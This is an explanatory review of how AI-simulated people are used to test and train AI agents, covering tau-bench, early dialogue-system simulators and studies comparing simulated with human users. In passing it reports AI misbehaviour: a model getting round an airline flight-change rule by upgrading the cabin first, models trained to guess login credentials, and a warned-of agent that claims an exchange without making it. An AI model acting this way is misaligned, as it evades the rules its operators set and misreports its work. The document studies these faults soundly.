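# Risks of evaluating and training AI agents with AI-simulated people

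## How simulated people are used to test and train AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. A customer-service agent, for example, can look up an order, change a flight or issue a refund by calling software functions known as tools. Many agents deal with people, so a developer who wants to test or improve one needs someone for it to talk to, often thousands of times. Developers now commonly use a user simulator, which is a second language model prompted to act as a customer, patient or colleague. How well the simulator stands in for a real person affects every result of the testing or training.

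Developers also need a way to grade the agent's performance. If the task has a checkable result, a few lines of code may be enough. Otherwise, developers often have another language model, called a judge, read the conversation and grade it. When developers train the agent to increase a numerical grade, that grade is called the reward.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the agent's learned way of choosing actions its policy (this is separate from a company's refund policy, which also comes up below). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, E[r], which is the average reward over the conversations that training produces. If a simulator writes the user's half of those conversations, the average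 covers only simulated users. Training then favours whatever earns reward with them, including habits that would annoy or mislead real people.

### One customer-service episode

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from the AI company Sierra that covers a shop and an airline. Each task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) begins with an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one shop task, the customer model plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received his order and wants to exchange two items: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The instruction also covers what he wants if no keyboard meets all his wishes. The agent has a written company policy, a set of tools, and a database of 500 invented customers and 1,000 orders.

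The customer asks for the exchange. Company policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so it asks for an email address, or a name and zip code, and the customer model supplies the details from its instruction. The agent then calls one tool to find the account, another to open the order, and others to list the keyboards and thermostats in stock. It proposes specific replacements, and should wait for the customer to agree before calling the exchange tool, which changes the order in the database. The policy allows one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the keyboard and forgets the thermostat cannot exchange the thermostat later. When the customer model has no more requests, it outputs a stop marker and the conversation ends.

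The scoring takes no account of how pleasant any of this was. A program compares the database as the agent left it with the database that a correct exchange would have produced, which the task's author worked out beforehand. Where the customer also needed a piece of information, such as the size of a refund, the program searches the agent's messages for it. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

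where r_action is 1 if the database matches and 0 if it does not, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information and 0 if they do not. The product can only be 0 or 1. An agent that gets the thermostat right and the keyboard wrong earns the same as one that did nothing.

This rule is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it can pass bad episodes and fail good ones. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a good episode, because an agent could skip a confirmation that company policy requires and still leave the database in the right state. The rule also assumes a single correct final state, so it fails a solution that the task's author did not foresee, even if the customer is happy with it. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 got round a restriction on changing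 flights in the airline tasks by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. According to the same post, the model's reasoning in such cases dwelt on the customer's troubles. It wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a simulated user who had to rebook after a death in the family. So the simulated customer's story can change what the agent does, even though the customer does not grade the agent.

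Sierra published a successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which the simulated customer can act as well as talk. It added telephone support tasks and gave the customer a mock phone with 30 functions, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair, and the scoring program then checks whether, say, mobile data works. The phone also constrains the simulated customer, because a model that reads the signal strength from software has less room to invent it. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 16% for the simulated customer in the telephone tasks, with 6% critical errors, against 40% and 12% in the older shop tasks. These rates are high for a measuring instrument, but the drop suggests that careful design of the simulated customer's environment can reduce errors substantially.

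### Partner, scorer and bystander

In τ-bench, the simulated person is only a conversation partner. Developers also use simulated users to rate the agent, a role that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from conversation. A model can fill in a satisfaction survey in a customer's place or pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) bases its reward on this second kind of judgment. The two roles require different abilities, because a simulated user can behave as people do in conversation without noticing what they would notice when rating the agent.

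A simulated person may also be a bystander, someone who is affected by the agent's actions but is not its user. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign to shift the opinions of simulated people. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and partly because success against simulated targets may not carry over to humans.

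One model can fill several of these roles at once. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, describes an investigator model that writes the user's messages and makes up the results that the agent's tools return, while a separate judge model scores the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes Simia, a system in which a single language model plays the user, the agent and the environment. Simia has produced more than 90,000 artificial steps of training data from a handful of real examples. A model can also have different roles across entries on the same leaderboard. In Steel.dev's τ-bench listing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appears as a contestant, as the simulated customer for the Chinese model GLM-5, and as part of the judging protocol for Claude Opus 4.5.

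### Why developers simulate, and how much

The most obvious reason to simulate people is that it is cheaper than recruiting them. In the original τ-bench experiments, a shop conversation cost less than a dollar, including both the agent and the simulated customer. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people, they needed 451 participants to get three conversations for each of 165 tasks. Reinforcement learning requires far more conversations than that, and they have to take place during the training run.

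Simulated customers can also repeat the same request many times, which makes it possible to measure an agent's reliability. Few human testers would make the same call eight times and behave comparably each time. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), which matters to a company with many similar callers.

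Simulation also permits controls that human studies do not. Barres and colleagues ran their telephone tasks again without a customer, giving the agent direct access to the phone's functions. The success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than when the agent had to guide a customer. Comparing the two runs separates difficulty in communicating from difficulty in working out the repair.

Simulated users also make it possible to run tests that would be indefensible with vulnerable volunteers. Anthropic checks how its models respond over long conversations about suicide, child safety and violent extremism. For each test, its policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages to match. A new set of tests on influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the simulated user gradually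 reveals a deceptive purpose.

Zhou and colleagues call simulating users the dominant approach to interactive testing and cite examples from customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% in mid-2025. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page listed 30 models with an average score of 78.6%, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Developers reported all 30 scores themselves. Independent evaluators also use simulated customers. Princeton's *Benchmark* page, for example, ranks agents on a cleaned-up subset of the τ-bench airline tasks. Simulated customers also appear in new benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026), which pairs a customer played by a model with a tool-using assistant, runs without human involvement, and uses fixed data so that others can reproduce the results. The version of Anthropic's behavioural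 audit described in the third-party summary runs 2,300 sessions for each model.

Simulated users are newer in training, but their use there is growing. *MUA-RL* (2025) puts a model-played user inside the reinforcement learning loop, so that the agent practises on whole conversations. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also trains service agents and measures them on τ²-bench. *LOGIGEN* (2026), by Zeng, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, generated 20,000 tasks in the style of τ-bench and trained a mid-sized model on them, first by imitation of correct solutions and then by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the database. The model's success rate on τ²-bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. Gains like this are part of the appeal, but the result doesn't show how the same agent would perform with people, because the customers in the final test are also models.

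### Three ways it can go wrong

Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of simulated customers and 60% of real ones. At least three faults could cause that gap, and the two percentages are not enough to identify which.

The simulator may not behave like real people. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of purchase, whereas a real customer would ask for help with a return "under Sarah". The agent then never has to ask for missing details, and in their study it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Evaluators can detect this fault by replacing the simulator with human users, keeping the agent, tasks and scoring the same, and comparing the results.

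Such a comparison can miss a shared error, in which the agent and whoever checks its work are wrong on the same case. In one τ-bench episode, the agent chose the wrong lamp for an exchange, and the simulated customer approved it. The score exposed the mistake because it depended on the database, which recorded the wrong lamp. If the score had depended on the customer's approval, the episode would have been a hidden failure, counted as a success. A simulator could write exactly like a human shopper and still approve the wrong lamp. One episode proves little, since an agent and an evaluator will sometimes both be wrong by chance. To show that they share errors, researchers need many cases with independently known answers, and have to compare how often both are wrong at once with what chance would produce. The choice of models for each role matters here, and a listing in which GPT-5.2 serves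 as contestant, customer and judge gives some reason to check for shared errors.

An agent can also learn to exploit its simulator, a fault that arises only through training. Zeng and colleagues warn that when a judge model supplies the reward, an agent may learn to produce convincing conversations without making the change the customer requested. For example, it might tell Yusuf Rossi, warmly and in detail, that his thermostat is on its way without ever calling the exchange tool. This is a warning rather than a measured result, but agents in training do exploit flaws of this general kind. Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use training tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password, and that training was rewarding attempts to guess one. In a later test with login screens, Mythos 5.1 and the other Claude models Anthropic tested tried to guess the credentials every time.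 That flaw was in the software and did not involve a simulated person.

Over thousands of training conversations, an agent may learn what a simulator rewards and exploit it, even if the simulator passed a comparison with human users before training. Researchers therefore need to look for evidence of exploitation in the trained agent. They can track an independent measure of success during training and check whether it diverges from the reward. They can also run a cross-simulator test, in which the agent talks to a simulator it did not train with. If the agent's success drops sharply there while an untrained agent's does not, training has probably fitted the agent to the peculiarities of one simulator.

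## Early experiments with simulated users in dialogue systems

Researchers were training conversational systems on simulated users long before language models could simulate people, and by 2005 they were training systems with one simulator and testing them with another. These systems booked flights or recommended restaurants, often by voice, and collected the details (a city, a date, a price range) a few at a time. Engineers called the component that chose the next step, such as asking for the date or confirming the city, the dialogue manager. Today it would be called the agent, and its "strategy" would be called the agent's policy.

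### Too few conversations

Engineers first wrote these strategies by hand, tried a few on volunteers and kept the best. Reinforcement learning could in principle search many more strategies, but it needed far more dialogue data than anyone had. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions a project with around 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, at a time when a typical collection held about 1,000 annotated dialogues. Even trivial systems easily had more than 100,000 combinations of state and action to try.

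Even a large collection of recorded calls gives little help in judging a strategy that no earlier system followed, because the recordings show only how callers replied to the old system, not how they would have answered different questions. Trial and error with live callers would have avoided that problem, but learning from scratch that way was still impractical, according to *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016).

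The usual solution was to fit a statistical model of callers to the available recordings, then train the dialogue manager against that model for as long as necessary.

### The first statistical simulators

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest such model in 1997. It worked with intentions instead of words, so that "I want to go to London" became "provide destination: London". For each system action a_s, the model held a probability for each possible user action a_u:

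P(a_u | a_s)

The bigram model chose the simulated user's next action based only on the system's last action. It got its name because researchers could estimate the probability of each reply by counting pairs of system and user actions in recordings. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) explains that the model's replies often made sense after the last question but not in the conversation as a whole.

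In 2000 Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert published a tighter version, which allowed only the replies expected for each kind of question. When the system asked for a detail, one probability governed whether the caller gave it, and another how many further details the caller volunteered. The simulation still kept no record of what the caller had said, so the caller could change destination halfway through. In 2004 Olivier Pietquin made the probabilities also depend on a fixed goal and on how often the caller had already given each detail, so a caller who had to keep repeating things could become more likely to hang up.

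Schatzmann and colleagues fitted the three models to real travel-booking conversations, but simple statistics were still enough to tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Researchers at the time usually tested a learned strategy on the same simulator it was trained on. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues objected that this amounts to testing a model on its training data. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators to the same 697 conversations, in which 97 people had used four hand-written booking systems. Then they trained one strategy on each simulator and tested each strategy on all three.

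The task was to book a one-way flight, which required four details: origin, destination, date and time. Each detail could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. In each turn, the system had four options for each detail: ask for it, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly (by mentioning it in passing) or leave it alone. Excluding the turn that left all four details alone, this gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible turns, and hanging up was the 256th. The system earned 20 points for a completed booking and lost one for every action.

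The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The factor γ (0.9 in this experiment) discounts later rewards. The factor α, which shrinks during training, sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. After 100,000 training cycles, the strategy was to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

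For the final comparison, a system earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 for each it confirmed, and lost one point per action. Each of the three learned strategies, tested on its own simulator, beat all four hand-written systems. Even the bigram strategy scored 129.9, against 108.2 for the best hand-written system. That margin was already suspect, because the learned strategy was scored with simulated callers and the hand-written system with real ones.

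The strategy trained on the bigram simulator fell to a score of 62.9 on Pietquin's simulator. The strategies trained on the two better simulators still did well on the bigram simulator, where all three strategies scored about the same. A researcher with only the bigram simulator therefore could not have told which strategy was bad.

Schatzmann and colleagues traced the collapse to the bigram strategy's habit, in many states, of implicitly confirming a detail without asking anything. The bigram simulator had learned from the recordings that callers say something after a turn containing an implicit confirmation, but it could not learn that such a confirmation on its own need not prompt an answer, so it kept answering. Pietquin's simulator mostly stayed silent, and the strategy spent turn after turn waiting for a reply. This is a clear early case of an agent learning to exploit its simulator.

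The same experiment also had a fault that the cross-simulator test could not detect. All three learned strategies opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they asked for more than 90% of the missing details in each state, whereas the hand-written systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have misunderstood more, been harder for the speech recogniser to follow, and hung up more often. A cross-simulator test can expose a simulator's flaw only if the second simulator lacks it, and none of the three simulated any reluctance to answer many questions at once.

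Instead of running a trial with people, the researchers checked whether recorded conversations that resembled a learned strategy had gone better than others. The correlations were weak but in the order one would hope for, at 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for the bigram.

### A caller with a goal and an agenda

In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues in the Cambridge group split the simulated user's state into a goal and an agenda. The goal has constraints, which describe what the user wants, and requests, which are the facts the user needs to find out. The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top.

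In one example, the user wants a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. The program turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, then stacks these acts with "bye" at the bottom. To speak, the simulated user takes a random, usually small, number of acts off the top of the stack. Here it takes two and asks for a bar serving beer.

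The system misrecognizes the request, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program pushes one new act onto the stack for each of these items. Wine contradicts the goal, so it pushes a correction. In response to the price question, it adds a new constraint (cheap) to the goal and pushes an act to communicate it. The correction is on top, so the user first insists on beer. The price stays on the stack until the next turn, when the user confirms the beer and mentions the price and the area together. The system then names a suitable bar and its street. The program fills in those two requests and deletes the matching acts, leaving only the phone number and the goodbye.

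The rules needed so few probabilities that the researchers could set them by hand, without any recordings. They used about 60,000 simulated conversations to train a dialogue manager that tracked several possible interpretations of what the user had said (the idea behind the "POMDP" in the title). When 40 people tried the system, it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), even though the speech recogniser got about 30% of words wrong. This is good evidence that a crude simulator can train a usable system. But the trial did not compare it with another system, so it could not show whether a better simulator would have trained a better system.

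In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) fitted the agenda's probabilities to the 160 recorded conversations and compared the resulting simulator with a hand-written agenda simulator that the group had refined over several months. In cross-simulator tests, policies trained on the fitted simulator did well on the hand-written one, but policies trained on the hand-written simulator did not do well on the fitted one. The policy from the fitted simulator also did better in a trial with 36 people, scoring 83 against 72 on a scale that gave 100 points for a completed task and subtracted one point per turn.

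The simulators were much worse at predicting the scores themselves. When there were few speech-recognition errors, conversations averaged about 95 points with the hand-written simulator, under 60 with the fitted one, and about 80 with people. Both simulators also predicted that training with artificial recognition errors would help, but it lowered most of the scores with people, because real users coped with errors far better than simulated ones. The fitted simulator was the less accurate predictor but produced the better policy, so a developer may need one simulator for training and another for testing.

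People were also imperfect judges. Users of the best policy believed they had completed 97.2% of their tasks but had actually completed 87.5%. Some had forgotten to ask for everything on their task sheet, and some had not noticed that the system recommended the wrong place.

### Six simulators for one restaurant task

The most thorough comparison from before language-model simulators is *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019), which tested six simulated users for a restaurant search. Three followed a hand-written agenda, and two used a small neural network, trained on human conversations, to choose what to do next. In each group, one simulator filled in templates and another retrieved sentences that real users had written. The third agenda simulator generated new sentences. The sixth simulator was a single network that chose both what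 to do next and how to word it.

The researchers trained one system on each simulator, using the same reward for every system, and then ran every system against every simulator 200 times. Ten volunteers read sample conversations and rated the simulators. 100 crowdworkers tried each system with a set goal and reported whether it had solved their problem (1 for yes, 0.5 for partly, 0 for no).

| Simulator used in training | Readers' rating of the simulator | System's success on that simulator | Average success over all six | Solved, according to human users |
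|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 0.965 | 0.573 | 0.823 |
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 0.983 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 0.978 | 0.616 | 0.781 |
| Single network | 2.64 | 0.798 | 0.461 | 0.607 |

When the six systems are ranked by success on the simulator each was trained with, the worst system correctly comes last, but the best comes fifth. The rank correlation between training-simulator success and the human verdicts is about 0.14, compared with 0.83 for average success over all six simulators. Leaving each system's own simulator out of its average does not change the order. But there are only six systems, and the human scores have margins of 0.05 to 0.07, so the order of the middle three is uncertain. The gap is also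 smaller with linear correlation, at 0.77 for the training simulator and 0.86 for the average, mainly because the single-network system did badly on everything.

Readers' opinions of the simulators did not predict how well the simulators trained dialogue systems. Readers liked the learned simulator with templates best, but it trained the second-worst system. Templates read well because people wrote them, but they give a system little practice with varied language. The system trained with the agenda-based simulator with templates succeeded 97.5% of the time with that simulator. When Shi and colleagues kept the agenda but replaced the templates with real users' sentences, the same system's success rate fell to 54%.

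The systems trained on learned simulators succeeded in only 20% to 36% of conversations with the agenda-based simulators. The learned simulators had kept to the most common paths through the human data and rarely asked whether there were other options, while the agenda had an explicit rule for that request. Human data had helped in 2009, when researchers used it to set the probabilities inside an agenda. It worked less well here, probably because replacing the agenda also removed the rules for less common requests.

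### How much depended on the small tasks

An agenda works when a user's whole purpose can be written as a list of details. Shi and colleagues note that writing agenda rules for a negotiation would be impractical. The bigram model made its mistake because it remembered only one step, and a language model that reads the whole conversation can avoid that mistake. Language models also vary their wording far more than a set of templates does, so the fall from 97.5% to 54% is a poor estimate of what would happen today.

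Simulated users have remained too cooperative since those limits were overcome. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers volunteer an order number before anyone asks, much as the earlier simulated callers would answer four questions at once. Testing a system on the simulator that trained it also remains a problem in systems with more than 81 states, because the test repeats whatever mistakes the simulator made in training. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still described the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training with simulated users.

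We can learn little from the early work about errors that an agent and its evaluator share, because nobody had yet built the agent, the simulated user and the judge from the same kind of model. The dialogue managers were tables or small networks, the simulators mostly relied on counts and rules, and a program checked success against a known goal.

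## Simulated and human users compared on the same tasks

In four studies, researchers repeated simulated tests with people in place of the simulated users, keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Two used τ-bench, one covered medical advice, and one covered maths tutoring and document writing. People behaved differently from simulators in all four, but the effect on the agent's score varied widely.

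### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 human customers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them the instructions that τ-bench normally gives its simulated customer. Participants chatted with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ended the conversation when they thought it was finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and shop tasks, producing 495 conversations. The same agent then did the same tasks with 31 simulators. Of these, 27 were general-purpose models, and developers had fine-tuned the other four to talk like users or like people in general.

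The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and 77.8% of those with the most helpful general-purpose simulator. It succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

One task, returning an air purifier, shows how a simulator makes the agent's work easier. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again when the agent could not find the account, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared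 with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49.0%.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The four D scores cover behaviour: communication style (D1), how much information the user gives and when (D2), questions and expressions of uncertainty (D3), and reactions when things go wrong (D4). Each is an average over simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

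100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. GPT-4o's score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

ECE, the expected calibration error, compares outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and take the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users in each bin:

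ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here S_b is the set of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are success rates. The bins matter because opposite errors can cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% success in simulation and 80% with people, and half are hard, with 40% and 50%. Both overall rates are 65%, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

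The last part, Eval, measures how closely a model's answers to the survey match those of the people who had the conversation.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
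| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, well below the 92.7 for groups of people compared with each other, but much of that gap is in style. Simulators compare better on calibration error. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points because different people had different conversations, and 24 of the 31 simulators differed from people by between 8.1 and 14.3 points. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the overall success rates, so the simulator behind the 77.8% figure, which inflated the success rate by 14 points, must be one of the few worst calibrated.

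The index also averages measures that a developer may want to see separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human outcomes as well as a second group of people did, yet it has one of the lowest indexes in the study because it talked so little like a customer. A developer could reasonably use it to estimate this agent's success rate, but it would be a poor choice for testing how the agent handles a curt or irritated customer.

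Using a stronger model does not reliably make simulated customers more faithful. Within OpenAI's GPT series, models with higher ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena simulated customers more faithfully, but other model families showed no dependable relation. A more detailed prompt did not help either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, and tested this on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may well exist.

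The behaviour scores are rough because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The reaction score, for instance, counts angry or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Zhou and colleagues also had models rate the agent, and looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more favorably than the participants did. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like (no, partially or yes), its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a scale that spans two points. Part of this difference may come from the website, which showed participants some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use and so made it look long-winded. GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but it rated task success slightly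 lower than people did.

The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a reward of 1. The statistical association between their judgments and the rewards was 0.168, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

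Zhou and colleagues conclude that the binary reward misses what users care about. It clearly misses smoothness and tone, which it was never meant to measure. The disagreement about success is harder to interpret, because customers can't see the database. Someone whose agent exchanged the wrong lamp may still be satisfied, as some users were in Schatzmann and Young's 2009 trial. In other cases the customer will have been right and the scoring wrong, since later audits found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. Someone would have to check the conversations against the database to tell these cases apart, and until then neither the reward nor the customer's judgment can be used to test the other's accuracy.

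### Differences between groups of people

An average over human users may combine people who get very different results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Each participant did four tasks. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Most groups had about 40 participants.

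| Age | Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| 18–34 | US, AAVE | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| 18–34 | India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| 18–34 | Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| 18–34 | Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| 35–54 | US, Standard American English | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| 35–54 | US, AAVE | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | US, Standard American English | 52.1 | 14.5 |
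| 55+ | US, AAVE | 33.4 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers'. The difference was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew with age, from 8 percentage points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, though the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. All the AAVE speakers in the sample were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the study can't show whether dialect or some other difference between the groups caused the gap. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

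The calibration errors are less informative than they seem. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results, which averaged 50% because of how they chose the tasks, so a group with whom the agent does badly will tend to have a large error. Small samples also inflate the error. A group of 40 people produces about 27 conversations at each of six difficulty levels, so chance alone would give even a perfect simulator an error of around 7 points. Differences of two or three points between age bands therefore mean little. The overall difference between the two dialects, 11.7 against 20.3 points, is more convincing because it rests on more people. A developer who tests with one standard simulated customer gets a single success rate, which cannot reveal an 11-point difference between groups of customers.

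Telling the simulator whom to imitate did not solve this. When Seshadri and colleagues gave GPT-4o a typical first name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. These differences could easily be noise, given the sample sizes.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or the tasks may have been in its training data, since τ-bench was public before the model's release. A published τ-bench score therefore means little unless the simulator is named.

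### Are the hardest tasks easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from 0 to 5. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants.

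That looks like a gap of 31 points, but five runs are too few to show that a task's true success rate is zero. Suppose the agent's true rate on some task is 30.8% with the simulator as well. The probability of five failures in a row is

(1 − 0.308)⁵ ≈ 0.16,

so about one such task in six would end up in the lowest group through bad luck. Run it again with anyone, human or simulated, and it would probably do better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects the top of the scale as well, because a task with a true rate of 90% has a 59% chance of five successes in five runs, and would then look worse with people even if people made no difference. How much of the 31 points this explains depends on how many of the 115 tasks had middling success rates, which nobody can read off five runs. The finding about the hardest tasks is weak evidence until someone repeats it with fresh simulated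 runs.

The opposite error, on moderately difficult tasks, is harder to attribute to regression to the mean. Tasks with three simulated successes out of five (60%) had a success rate of only 39.0% with American participants. Regression to the mean would raise the rate slightly, towards the average of about 68% for all shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. However, the 39.0% figure is based on only three tasks.

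A further experiment shows that the difficulty levels are unstable. Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times. Eleven tasks changed level, which the researchers took as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But chance could account for most of these changes, because a task with a true success rate of 60% would change level about three times in four even if the prompt stayed the same. The researchers also regrouped the tasks by their new scores, which reintroduced the same selection problem. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty bins are more stable because they average the agent's results over all 31 simulators.

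### Medical advice

In customer service, a simulated customer mostly has to pass on facts from its instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms also has to decide which facts matter and whether to believe the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants chose one of five responses and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

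When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. These participants chose the right response about as often as the control group but were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions.

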